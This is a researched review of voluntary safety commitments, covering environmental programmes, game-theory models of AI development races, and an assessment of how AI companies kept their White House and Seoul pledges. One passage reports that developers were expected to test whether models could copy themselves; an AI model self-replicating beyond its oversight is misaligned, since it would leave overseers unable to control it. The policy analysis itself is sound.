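Delmas and Montes-Sancho (2009), in *Voluntary Agreements to Improve Environmental Quality*, followed 132 large investor-owned utilities, which produced 61% of US electricity between 1995 and 2000. The early joiners had helped negotiate the rules and signed at a ceremony with Vice President Al Gore in March 1995. The study compared their carbon dioxide emissions per unit of electricity with those of companies that signed later, after adjusting for self-selection.

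Early joiners reduced their emissions significantly more than companies that never joined, but late joiners did not. Participants as a whole did not differ significantly from non-participants. An earlier study of 50 utilities, which covered only 1995 to 1997, also found no significant difference.

The overall result is slightly puzzling, because companies signed only 18 of the 124 agreements after the ceremony. Unless late joiners were much more common among the 132 large utilities, the early joiners' extra cuts were probably modest or hard to measure precisely. Emissions per unit of electricity also don't capture everything the companies promised. A utility could have kept its promise by planting trees or helping its customers use less power, without changing that figure.

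Early joiners depended more on regulators than late joiners did, and they operated in states whose members of Congress voted more often for environmental laws. They were also more visible and more closely connected to the trade association, and they had already spent more on pollution controls. A future law was a real danger to these companies, and they had already done some of the work. They also hoped to get credit for their cuts if the government later introduced permits.

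Companies that joined later had less to fear from a law, but staying out could still hurt them. Nine months after the ceremony, the Council on Economic Priorities, a nonprofit, put Virginia Power on a list of the country's worst polluters, partly because it had not joined. Signing was an easy way to avoid that kind of criticism. In October 1996 the department announced that participants had pledged almost half the cuts the United States had promised at the 1992 world environmental summit. Delmas and Montes-Sancho suggest that companies joining after this could assume the programme would succeed without their help.

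### More signatories, similar effects

In *The Effectiveness of Voluntary Environmental Programs*, Morgenstern and Pizer summarise a comparison of seven programmes in the United States, Europe and Japan. Their fuller account in *Resources* gives estimated effects of between zero and 28%. The largest came from 33/50, the only one of the seven that wasn't about energy or climate. The others all reduced emissions by less than 10%, typically by about 5%.

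Incentives varied widely among the six energy programmes. Denmark taxed industrial carbon emissions but returned almost all of the tax to energy-intensive firms that signed an agreement. A firm had to let auditors look for ways to save energy and then carry out the measures that would pay for themselves quickly enough. If it didn't, it had to repay the full rebate. Studies found savings of 2% to 8%, although the higher figure came from a few firms.

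German industry got a much easier bargain in 1995, when its main associations promised to cut carbon dioxide emissions to 20% below their 1990 level by 2005 and the government signalled that it would not introduce an energy tax. Morgenstern and Pizer class this among the programmes with the weakest incentives and effects. A weak effect is roughly what we would expect from the pre-emption argument once firms have won the concession they wanted, but one country's experience can't establish the argument.

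Stronger incentives improved results slightly and raised enrolment much more. In Britain, almost every eligible site, about 12,000 in all, joined a set of agreements linked to an energy tax. If a programme cuts participants' emissions by 5%, total emissions fall by about 2.5% when half the industry joins and by 5% when every firm does. The threat of a tax can therefore double the benefit even if no individual firm tries harder.

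Seven programmes are too few to separate the effect of incentives from that of their other differences. Morgenstern and Pizer also warn that an economic slowdown in Japan made it hard to tell what the programme there had achieved. They conclude that governments that want deep cuts need mandatory programmes.

### Inspections and threats

In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Short and Toffel (2010) studied which American industrial plants kept a promise to police themselves, using plants regulated under the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Plants were more likely to keep the promise when regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and less likely if they had made it under an explicit threat of sanctions.

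An inspection is also a kind of threat, but inspectors who visit regularly will come whether or not the firm has promised anything, and they may notice if it ignores its promise. When officials explicitly threaten to penalize a firm unless it makes a promise, the firm may be able to satisfy them just by making it.

Suppose a firm faces a $5 million fine unless it signs a code. Signing costs $100,000 in paperwork, and complying would cost another $2 million. The firm will sign. If the fine for breaking the code is also $5 million, it will comply only if it thinks inspectors have more than a 40% chance of catching it. Without inspections, the threat would lead the firm to sign the code but not follow it.

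Short and Toffel put more weight on motives. Managers who choose to police their own plant may feel responsible for doing it properly, while those who give in to a threat may feel that signing is enough. Another possible explanation is that officials threaten the plants they trust least. Short and Toffel did find that plants with poor compliance records were less likely to keep their promises, which suggests that a voluntary code may do little to reform the worst firms.

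Their results seem to conflict with the evidence from the government programmes, where firms under pressure joined and some of them did what they had promised. The conflict is smaller if pressure affects whether firms join differently from whether they keep their promises. Recent trouble with inspectors made firms more likely to join 33/50, and political pressure made utilities more likely to join Climate Challenge early. After 33/50 began, inspectors kept visiting participants' plants about as often as other plants, and firms had to report their toxic releases to a public register. The early joiners of Climate Challenge were unusually visible, and they faced the threat of an industry-wide law, which no single company could remove by joining.

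Surveillance can't explain everything, because the government also had carbon emissions figures for the utilities that joined late, and they did no better than companies outside the programme. Reporting figures puts little pressure on a firm that sets its own target and faces no penalty for missing it, which was also the case under Responsible Care in its early years. Early joiners had other advantages too, since they had helped write the rules and had already begun to invest.

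None of these studies varied threats and inspections independently, so the explanation remains tentative. A regulator could test it by inviting firms to join a code, sending warning letters to a random half of them, and scheduling extra inspections for a second random half drawn independently from the same firms. If the explanation is right, the letters would mainly get more firms to sign, and the inspections would mainly improve conduct.

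Until somebody runs such a test, fewer inspections look like a risky reward for signing. The EPA's later Performance Track programme offered participants faster reviews of some permits, which rewards a firm without making breaches harder to detect. But it also let participants report less often, which could make breaches easier to hide.

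## What do models of an AI race say about promises to go slower?

Researchers could follow thousands of chemical plants for years to see whether a safety code worked, but they have no past races to build advanced AI to compare. Economists and game theorists instead build simplified models of such a race and calculate what self-interested developers would do. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models a race in which developers can promise each other beforehand to act safely. If one breaks its promise, the other party or an outside institution can slow it down.

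### Punishing only those who promised

In each round of this race, a developer either takes safety precautions or skips them and advances faster, 1.5 times as fast in most of the examples. The first to finish wins a large prize, and developers that finish together share it. But a winner that skipped precautions may suffer a setback and lose everything.

If skipping precautions carries a 60% risk of a setback, two developers in Han and colleagues' model are in a prisoner's dilemma. Two safe developers get half the prize each. If only one skips precautions, it has a 40% chance of keeping the whole prize and needs only two thirds of the time to win it. The model averages a developer's winnings over the rounds it takes to earn them, so being the only one to skip is worth 0.4 × 1.5, or 0.6 of the prize. Two unsafe developers get 0.3 each, and a safe developer gets nothing against an unsafe one.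 These figures leave out the small costs and revenues along the way.

When the risk is below about 33%, two developers that both skip precautions do better than two that both take them. Above about 78%, developers end up taking precautions without any agreement. A promise can help between these two levels, where developers would do better if they took precautions but tend to end up skipping them.

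Han and colleagues simulated a population of 100 developers that meet in pairs and tend to copy whichever strategies earn the most. Some developers never make promises, some promise and keep their word, some promise and cheat, and some keep their word and punish partners that cheat. When risk was moderate and punishing took little from the punisher's own payoff, the punishers came to dominate and most development became safe.

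Punishment cut a cheat's speed from 1.5 to 0.5, half the speed of a safe developer. In one version of the model, punishing a cheat also slowed the punisher from 1 to 0.7, so it could still win. In another, the punisher's speed fell to zero, which let the cheat finish first, and some cheats survived in the population. Having an institution do the punishing avoids this problem because no competitor has to slow itself down.

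In Han and colleagues' model, a developer that never promised anything can take risks without punishment. They allow this because both developers gain from speed when the risk is low, and a regulator may not know how risky a technology is until many people use it. Punishing everyone who skipped precautions could hold back development that was worth the risk. In the simulations, developers that stay out of the agreement dominate at low risk, where their speed does the most good.

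Refusing to promise doesn't benefit a developer when the risk is moderate. Developers that are willing to promise take precautions only with a partner that promises too, so one that refuses finds few cautious rivals to exploit. The model therefore depends on enough developers making "I will if you will" promises. *Evolution of Coordination Through Institutional Incentives* (2025), a later study of commitments, similarly found that getting players to join an agreement matters as much as making them comply with it.

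The case for leaving outsiders alone is weaker if their risks endanger other people. In this model, a setback harms only the developer that skipped precautions, so "beneficial" means beneficial to the developers. The parties can also punish a cheat by cutting its speed by two thirds, which few companies can do to a competitor. Han and colleagues suggest that legal contracts could secure compliance, but a promise that a court enforces is no longer a voluntary code. They also mention damaging a cheat's reputation, which doesn't require a court but may slow the cheat much less than the punishment in the model.

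### A disaster that ends both firms' profits

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models a danger that the firms share. Two firms each choose a speed between 0 and 1 and can change it at any time. A safety threshold represents the level of capability that safety research and institutions can cope with. It rises at a constant speed *g*, which is slower than the firms' top speed. While both firms are at or below the threshold, there is no risk of disaster. Once the more advanced firm goes above it, a disaster may happen at any moment and permanently end both firms' profits. The danger may grow as that firm moves further above the threshold.

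Racing means going at full speed whatever happens. Under pacing, the firm behind goes at full speed until it catches up, while the leader decides when to stop and wait. Once they are level, they both wait if they are above the safety threshold, until it rises to their level. They then advance at the same speed as the threshold. But if they are too far above it, they race because they would lose too much by waiting. Firms that intend to pace therefore need to start before their capabilities get far ahead of what is safe.

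The outcome depends on how dangerous racing is. Let α be the amount a firm's profits rise with one more unit of its own capability, and β the amount they fall with one more unit of its rival's. The effective hazard is the constant rate of disaster that would make racing from the threshold as costly as it actually is. The table gives the general cutoffs and their values when α is 2, β is 1 and *g* is 0.5.

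| Effective hazard | In the example | What the firms can sustain |
|---|---|---|
| **Below (1 − *g*)(α − β)** | Below 0.5 | Only racing |
| **Between the two cutoffs** | 0.5 to 1 | Racing or pacing |
| **Above (1 − *g*)α** | Above 1 | Only pacing |

A firm that races instead of pacing gains an extra 1 − *g* units of capability per unit of time. If both firms race, each one's profits grow faster by (1 − *g*)(α − β). When the hazard is below this amount, both firms prefer to race, and a promise to go slower would commit them to something neither wants. A leader that slows down alone gives up growth of (1 − *g*)α. When the hazard is above this second amount, the leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does, so the race cannot last.

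A promise is most useful at intermediate hazards. With an effective hazard of 0.9 and a discount rate of 3, two firms that are level earn 0.40 for each unit of current profit if they both pace, compared with 0.345 if they race. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples with these numbers, a firm slightly ahead of a racing rival would earn 0.340 by slowing down alone and then racing again, a little less than the 0.345 it gets by racing immediately. This makes the choice between racing and pacing an assurance game, in which a credible promise can be enough for both to pace, although Fudenberg and Koh don't model promises.

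Faster progress in safety makes pacing easier to sustain, because a firm gives up less speed by keeping to the threshold. If *g* rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the cutoffs in the example fall from 0.5 and 1 to 0.2 and 0.4. A constant hazard of 0.45, which was too low to sustain pacing before, would then be high enough to rule out racing. Patience also helps sustain pacing when the danger grows as a race continues, much as it helps rivals keep a promise in a repeated game.

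Greater danger also makes pacing easier, but only because it threatens the firms' own profits. The firms ignore everyone else's losses, so both could choose to race even when the danger is far too high for the public. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms took some account of those losses.

### Capabilities that rivals cannot see

These results assume that each firm can see the other's progress immediately. AI developers test and use models internally before releasing them, so Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms whose new capabilities stay hidden for a fixed time. They assume that hidden capabilities earn no profit and cause no danger until the firm deploys them, though a model used only internally could also do harm.

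Suppose one firm secretly starts to race while its rival paces. The rival notices only when the first of the new models comes out. By then the cheat has been at full speed for the whole delay, *L*, and has built a lead of *L*(1 − *g*). The rival can start racing too, but no faster than the cheat, so it closes the gap only if the cheat slows down. The cheat keeps the extra profit until a disaster ends it.

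Pacing is worth 0.40 in the example, whatever the delay. With a constant hazard of 0.9, breaking away is worth 0.345 if the rival can respond immediately, but more than 0.40 if the delay *L* exceeds about 0.61. Pacing therefore fails if capabilities stay hidden for longer than that. In that time, a firm at full speed would more than triple its own profits if its rival stood still. Fudenberg and Koh find that pacing holds at high hazards however long the delay, and fails at low hazards even if the delay is very short, because the firms prefer to race anyway.

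A developer could therefore gain by letting outsiders see its unreleased work. Fudenberg and Koh suggest embedding evaluators in developers, and give METR, an organisation that tests AI models, as an example. If the evaluators reported progress promptly, rivals would respond to a secret race almost as quickly as to an open one. The evaluators would need access to models still in development, since a report on finished products would come too late to stop the developer from gaining a lead.

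Evidence that a rival has slowed down also matters. In Fudenberg and Koh's earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (2026), a firm that stops cannot start again, and its rival learns of the stop only from a later signal. In one equilibrium, each firm keeps racing as long as it has no sign that the other has stopped, and since neither stops, neither ever gets that sign.

### How much safety must a month's delay buy?

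Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, asks how much extra safety would persuade an AI lab to accept one more month of delay. In Gan's model, the race begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses what share of its computing power to spend on making its AI more capable. Going slower leaves more time for safety research before the most dangerous AI systems arrive. A catastrophe at any lab destroys what every lab stood to gain.

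Gan measures danger by cumulative hazard, which adds up the monthly rates of catastrophe over the whole race. Let *V* be the amount by which cumulative hazard falls if every lab takes a month longer. Under a common rule all the labs are delayed equally, so nobody loses ground. The only cost is waiting a month longer for the reward, which each lab discounts at a monthly rate *r*. The labs as a group should therefore accept the delay if

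*V* ≥ *r*.

A lab that slows down alone faces a worse trade-off. With *N* equal labs, it reduces cumulative hazard by only *V*/*N*, because its models account for one *N*th of the hazard. It still bears the full loss from waiting, *r*, and becomes less likely to win the commercial prize that goes to the leading lab.

How much less likely depends on κ (kappa), which measures how much a head start matters. Each month of lead multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by e^κ. A month's delay reduces the lab's chance of winning, which starts at 1/*N*, by about κ × (1/*N*) × (1 − 1/*N*). If the prize makes up a share π of everything the labs together stand to gain, this costs the lab a fraction κ(*N* − 1)π/*N* of its expected reward. It should therefore accept the delay only if

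*V*/*N* ≥ *r* + κ(*N* − 1)π/*N*.

Multiplying both sides by *N* gives

*V* ≥ *Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π.

Gan uses three labs, a discount rate of 0.25% a month, a κ of 7.5% a month and a prize that makes up half of what the labs could gain. Under a common rule, a month's delay is worth accepting if it reduces cumulative hazard by at least 0.25 percentage points. A racing lab requires a reduction of 0.75 + 7.5, or about 8.3 points, which is 33 times as large. Most of the difference comes from the fear of losing the prize.

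In one model, racing labs spend 50% of their computing power on capability research and finish in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. The best common rule for the labs cuts this share to 0.06%, which is almost a halt. The race then takes 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 6%. If the labs would accept a delay of no more than 12 months, the best common rule would still leave a 47% chance of catastrophe.

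### How far to trust these numbers

The 18 months and the 75% are inputs that Gan took from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so the model doesn't show that a race would take 18 months. He then chose κ so that racing labs would spend exactly 50% on capability research. He describes the numbers as a scenario, not as estimates of any lab's capabilities or of the real risk.

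The results are sensitive to these inputs. If a head start mattered half as much, racing labs would devote only 8% of their computing power to capability research, take 29 months and face a 49% chance of catastrophe. With a fourth lab, they would devote as much computing power to capability research as the model allows. Gan also tried a scenario in which full-speed development carries a 25% chance of catastrophe instead of 75%. A racing lab would then accept a month's delay only if it reduced cumulative hazard by at least 1.7 points, about seven times the reduction required under a common rule.

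If the risk is below about 12%, no value of κ in the model makes labs choose the 50% share that Gan assumes, because they would go faster even without a prize for the leader. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher puts the risk at 5% to 10%, but he argues that the risk of a full-speed race should be higher than these general estimates.

The basic comparison depends much less on the inputs. A lab that slows down alone bears all the losses from its delay but gets only part of the benefit, so it needs a larger gain in safety to justify slowing down than the labs would need if they acted together. This holds whether the ratio is 33 or 7, and even if a head start brings no advantage.

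### What one lab can do alone

If one of the three labs slows down to the common rule's 0.06%, the other two cut their research share from 50% to 35%, probably in part because they have one fewer serious competitor. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, which according to Gan is 27% of the reduction the labs would achieve if all three followed the rule.

In this scenario, one lab's restraint helps somewhat and doesn't provoke the others into going faster. But a lab that nearly stops its research gives up almost all chance of the prize, and the race remains very dangerous. A more modest cut achieves even less. If one lab reduces its share to 10%, its rivals reduce theirs only to 46% and the chance of catastrophe is still 68%, compared with 52% if all three reduce theirs to 10%.

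Gan applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026, in which six companies accepted safety controls and audits but no limit on speed. He concludes that the accord won't slow the race, because a lab still has as much to gain from going faster. He also thinks that a pledge by the signatories to go slower would not hold. At the common rule's pace, another month's delay reduces cumulative hazard by 0.25 points, but a lab deciding alone would require a reduction of 8.3 points to accept that delay.

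Audits could still reduce the danger by making labs devote more of their computing power to safety. If every lab raised that share from 5% to 25%, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 54%. It would fall further if the labs did not also raise their capability research from 50% to 75%, which they do because a safer race makes speed less dangerous. Similarly, if audits made safety research 25% more productive, the chance of catastrophe would fall to 63% at the old speed but only to 66% once the labs sped up.

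The model probably exaggerates the labs' response. Labs can spend 25% on safety and 75% on capability research, leaving nothing for customers, because the model omits revenue from selling AI services. A real company would have to explain to its investors why it had stopped serving customers. Gan also says that his model cannot measure how well the audits would work.

He finds one way to slow the race without a rule on speed. If every lab immediately published everything it learned about making AI more capable, nobody could get ahead, and each lab would have to weigh the full danger of its own research. The labs would then choose the same pace as under the common rule. But even a short delay in publishing would give a lab a head start, and foreign rivals could read the research too. Evaluators who reported a lab's progress but not its methods would help rivals less.

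### Why the two models disagree

Fudenberg and Koh find that restraint can sustain itself, while Gan finds that each lab would abandon it. The results differ mainly because each lab in Gan's model chooses one research share and keeps it for the whole race, so a lab can break its promise without the others speeding up in response.

The table uses Gan's formulas and the three-lab scenario to show how this affects a lab's incentives. Each lab either follows the common rule or races at 50%. The prize is worth 3 units to a lab, and surviving without winning it is worth 1.

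| | Both rivals follow the rule | Both rivals race |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab follows the rule** | 1.6 | 0.3 |
| **Lab races** | 2.2 | 0.5 |

The labs again face a prisoner's dilemma. A lab that races while its rivals go slower raises the chance of catastrophe from 6% to about 39%. But it finishes 51 months before them, which gives it a 96% chance of the prize if there is no catastrophe, so it still gains by breaking its promise.

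The temptation to break the promise depends on keeping that 51-month lead. If the other labs noticed after a few months and started racing too, the lead would be much shorter and the outcome closer to the 0.5 that each lab gets when all three race. A lab that expected this would have good reason to keep its promise and get 1.6.

The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can respond in this way. They can sustain permanent pacing with a trigger strategy if the hazard is no higher than the upper cutoff and both prefer pacing together to racing together. Under such a strategy, each firm paces only as long as the other does.

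Their firms also compete indefinitely, while Gan's labs compete for a single prize that ends the contest. If his labs could respond to each other, restraint would be easier, but the threat of retaliation might not deter a lab in the last months of the race.

Gan lists the fixed research shares among his model's limits. In a companion paper, *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), he studies two countries that pause AI development, monitor each other and can resume if they discover a secret advance. Cooperation is possible in this model as long as the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than either country gains from the pause.

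The pause gets harder to sustain as it goes on. Computing power keeps growing, so a country that cheated could catch up faster and its rival would have less time to respond. In Gan's example, the country behind needs 12 months to catch up at the start of the pause but fewer than six after two years. Cooperation remains possible for about 19 months, or about 32 if monitoring costs half as much. If monitoring costs twice as much, the countries can't sustain a pause at all. These figures are illustrative too, but they suggest that the longer a pledge to go slower lasts, the faster countries must detect cheating.

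AI developers can change their plans halfway through a race, so models with fixed research shares are too pessimistic. But developers can't observe each other's unreleased systems the way firms can in the basic version of Fudenberg and Koh's model, so the version with hidden capabilities is probably the better guide. Even in that version, both firms know exactly where the safety threshold is. AI developers don't, and in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment that kind of uncertainty was enough to make most students break their pledges.

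### How people behave in a simulated race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how real people play a race similar to the one Han and colleagues had modelled. They recruited 471 people online and asked each pair to act as two companies developing a technology. The main regressions included 338 of them.

In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moved a player forward one step. Unsafe moved them 1.5 steps and gave a larger immediate payoff. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 units, but could lose everything they had earned in the task if they had a setback. The risk of a setback rose in proportion to the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum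 of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

Fernández Domingos and Han registered their hypotheses in advance, and the data supported none of them. Players facing a maximum risk of 90% chose Unsafe about as often as those facing 60%. Players who took more risk in a separate gambling task weren't noticeably more likely to choose Unsafe. Many people in the 90% group chose Unsafe even though a player who did so every round and won would have only a 10% chance of keeping the money.

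The clearest other pattern in the data was that players tended to copy their opponent's last choice. If the opponent had chosen Unsafe in the previous round, the odds that a player would choose Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high, after adjusting for the player's own last choice and position in the race. Players who chose Unsafe in the first round also tended to do so later.

The evidence that falling behind makes people take risks is weaker than the paper's title implies. When both players had just chosen Safe, each extra step of lead reduced a player's odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter. This effect was barely statistically significant, and it was not significant when the analysis left out the player's first choice. But when a player had just chosen Unsafe and the opponent Safe, players further ahead were estimated to be slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again.

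These patterns came from an exploratory search, so they need to be confirmed with new data. Fernández Domingos and Han also caution that the patterns are only associations. A player's choice depends on the whole history of the race, so the analysis cannot isolate the effect of the opponent's last move.

If the pattern is real, people behave more like Fudenberg and Koh's firms, which watch each other and respond, than like labs that choose one speed and keep it. Responding to rivals could deter cheating but also spread a breach quickly. A developer that wrongly believed its rival had cut corners might do the same, giving the rival a real breach to copy.

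The experiment did not test pledges, since the players could not promise each other anything. A setback also hurt only the player who suffered it, so nobody had to fear a catastrophe caused by the other side. Fernández Domingos and Han leave commitments, monitoring and coordinated slowdowns to future experiments.

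## Have AI developers kept their safety promises?

The leading AI developers have signed two codes with governments since 2023, and several have also published their own rules on when they would stop developing or releasing a model. They have done much of what they promised on paper. They have been less reliable about deadlines, and some have rewritten their promise to pause, which was probably the most expensive one to keep.

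### What the companies signed

Seven companies accepted the White House commitments in July 2023: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more followed in September, and Apple joined in July 2024. According to Digital Watch's *Voluntary commitments from leading artificial intelligence companies* (2023), the companies promised to attack their own models to find dangers (red-teaming) and to share information about risks with governments and each other. They would protect their unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and run. They would also reward outsiders who reported flaws, help users recognise AI-generated sound and images, and publish reports on what their models could and couldn't do. Finally, they promised to study risks to society and to build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate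 change.

The companies said they were making these commitments "immediately" and intended to keep them until regulation covered the same issues. The text gave no dates for particular duties and named nobody to check whether the companies fulfilled them.

The July text also covered fewer models than it might seem to. Where it mentioned particular models, it applied only to those more powerful than any already on the market. The September version, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), instead covered any model more powerful than the company's own best. Suppose a company's best model scores 60 on a test and a rival's scores 90. If the company then releases a model that scores 80, the September wording covers it but the July wording doesn't.

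At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments announced. Nine of them had already signed the White House text. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that each company had to publish a safety framework by the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. The framework had to say at what point a model's risks would become intolerable and how the company would keep them below that point. Each company promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not do so.

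Each company set its own thresholds, although it was supposed to take advice from governments and others. It also had to explain how, "if at all", outsiders were involved in checking its compliance, so a company with no outside checks could satisfy this part of the code by disclosing that it had none.

### What sixteen companies disclosed

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Jennifer Wang and three colleagues scored all sixteen companies that signed the commitments. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence in what each company had published by the end of 2024. Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator, agreed on 76%, and settled the rest in discussion with the other two.

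OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%. Apple was last with 13%. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the eight that signed in September 2023.

The overall average is 53% in the latest version of the paper and 52% in the published abstract. Most of the difference seems to come from Palantir, a data analysis company. In the latest version, the table gives Palantir full marks for securing model weights, but the text gives it none. The average score for weight security is 23% with those marks and 17% without them.

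A low score may mean that a company disclosed little, not that it broke a promise. The companies had not promised to publish most of what Wang and colleagues looked for, and describing how they guard their model weights could help a thief. Some of the companies that scored zero on weight security also largely don't develop models. The 17% is therefore poor evidence of how well companies protected their weights, though it does show how little outsiders could find out.

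Public reporting is different because the companies had promised to publish. All sixteen described what their models could do, which also serves as advertising, but only Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI received credit for reporting safety evaluations. Some of the other eleven may never have released a model powerful enough for the commitment to apply, so they didn't necessarily all break it.

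High scores should also be read with caution. The average for labelling AI-generated material was 92%, but companies that made no audio or image models got full marks automatically. The eight that did make them averaged 84%. The scoring also rewarded useful steps but did not account for whether a company's other conduct undid them. Meta received the point for protecting children because it works with child safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

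The scores also don't measure whether a promise changed anything. In its account of how it had met its commitments, OpenAI (2025) wrote that it had started investing in security years before it launched ChatGPT. That early work may well satisfy the security commitment, but it can't have resulted from the commitment, which came later.

An earlier assessment, Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, looked more closely at quality. Published a year after the first signing, it reported that OpenAI's reward scheme for finding flaws excluded flaws in its models, and that Microsoft and Meta did not appear to test whether their models could copy themselves, a danger the commitments name. Meta replied that it tested for related hacking abilities. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher, told Transformer that the wording was so vague that a scheme excluding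 many model flaws arguably still complied.

By the end of 2024, OpenAI had full marks from Wang and colleagues for its reward schemes. Either OpenAI had widened the schemes or the scoring was more generous. The promise is worded so loosely that two careful assessors can disagree about whether the same scheme fulfils it.

### Late and missing documents

The Seoul promise is easier to check, because a company either published a safety framework by the deadline or it didn't. Some signatories had to do very little to keep it. Companies had begun publishing such documents in September 2023, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). On the day of the Seoul announcement, OpenAI said the commitments matched steps it had already taken, including adopting its own framework the year before.

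The deadline seems to have mattered much more to the others. Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI all published in the first ten days of February 2025, just before the Paris summit or as it opened. The deadline probably explains why six companies in three countries finished the same kind of document in the same ten days. This is some of the better evidence that a voluntary code has changed what AI developers do, although the only change it shows is that they published a document.

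The table shows what became of the promise among the sixteen original signatories, based on successive lists kept by METR.

| Signatories | Safety framework |
|---|---|
| **Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI, xAI** | Published by March 2025, xAI's at first only as a draft |
| **IBM, Samsung** | Published something narrower |
| **Inflection, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu** | None by December 2025 |

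Four more companies had joined by March 2025, and two of them, Magic and Nvidia, also published frameworks. That made twelve in METR's count that month, and there were still twelve in December. In June 2026, nearly 16 months after the deadline, Mistral and Zhipu (now called Z.ai) still had none, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Most companies that missed the deadline have not caught up, and there was no later date after the summit when anyone would count the frameworks again.

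Mistral responded that the index penalises companies that publish their models' weights. It told Axios that its customers decide how to deploy its models and can build in the safety controls they need (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026). That may be a reason for a different kind of framework, but it doesn't explain why Mistral hasn't published one after promising to.

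A company could also publish a framework without keeping the whole promise. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, reported nine days after the summit opened that most of the sixteen had not fully kept it, according to the Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025). The Future of Life Institute later criticised xAI's framework because no procedure connected its danger thresholds to decisions about releasing a model. This is close to symbolic compliance, because the framework doesn't oblige xAI to hold back a model that crosses a threshold.

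Governments have had trouble holding AI developers to promises made directly to them. At the Bletchley summit in November 2023, four large developers agreed to open their systems to testing before release. Politico reported the following April that three of them had yet to give Britain's AI Safety Institute the agreed access, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. The fourth had therefore taken on a burden its competitors had so far avoided.

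### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

In March 2025, Google let the public use Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, about three weeks before it published the model card, a short report on a model's abilities and safety tests. Google said that the first release was experimental and that it had tested the model for safety. In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking the Seoul commitments by this delay. Google replied that it was keeping the commitments and that outside testers, including the British government's institute, had examined the model.

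The wording of the commitments doesn't settle the argument. The White House commitments require a report for "all new significant model public releases within scope", with no exception for experiments, but they don't require the report to come out on the same day as the model. The Seoul commitments require companies to be open about how they are implementing them, but they also set no date for any particular model, and they let companies withhold sensitive details.

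Google's defence is therefore fair on the wording of the promise but weaker on its purpose. The reports were supposed to tell people about a model's dangers and limits, and people used this model for three weeks without that information. A future code could avoid the dispute by requiring the report on the first day anyone outside the company can use the model, whatever the company calls the release.

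### Promises the companies rewrote

The Future of Life Institute concluded in July 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause if their models became too dangerous. A company is harder to hold to a promise it has rewritten than to one whose deadline it has missed, because critics have to argue about whether it was entitled to make the change. Axios notes that the institute has long campaigned on catastrophic risks from AI, and that several of its seven reviewers share its concerns. Its grades reflect those reviewers' standards as well as the companies' promises. But the policies are public, and two of the changes are clear enough to examine in detail.

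On 15 April 2025, OpenAI added a provision to the second version of its Preparedness Framework under which it may lower its safeguards if another developer releases a highly dangerous system without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly and remain more protective than the other developer.

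OpenAI's clause is fairly careful for a competitor clause. It depends on an event that outsiders can often observe, and OpenAI would break the framework by using it secretly. However, OpenAI decides whether the conditions are met. The clause sets no date for restoring the old safeguards, and a company that never promised anything can trigger it.

Anthropic weakened its commitment to pause in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Earlier versions required it to pause if it could not make its models safe enough. Under the new version, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The 2.x versions had a narrower exception for competition, in a footnote saying that Anthropic might lower its required safeguards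 if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent ones. A reviewer for the Future of Life Institute noted that Anthropic also now promises only "consideration" of a pause.

A rival can avoid triggering OpenAI's clause by keeping good safeguards, so the clause gives it at least a small reason to keep them. Anthropic's pledge to pause depends instead on who is ahead. A close rival releases Anthropic from the pledge however careful that rival is, and it could restore the pledge only by falling back, which no competitor will choose to do. The pledge is also weakest in a close race, when the temptation to skip precautions is probably greatest.

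Anthropic replaced its promise to pause with a policy of publishing plans for improving safety and regular reports on risk, with outside review of some reports. The Future of Life Institute still gave Anthropic's framework a B−, the highest grade among the nine companies it assessed. A company could reasonably prefer commitments it expects to keep to a pause it expects to abandon under pressure. But reports only inform the public of a danger that a pause would have reduced.

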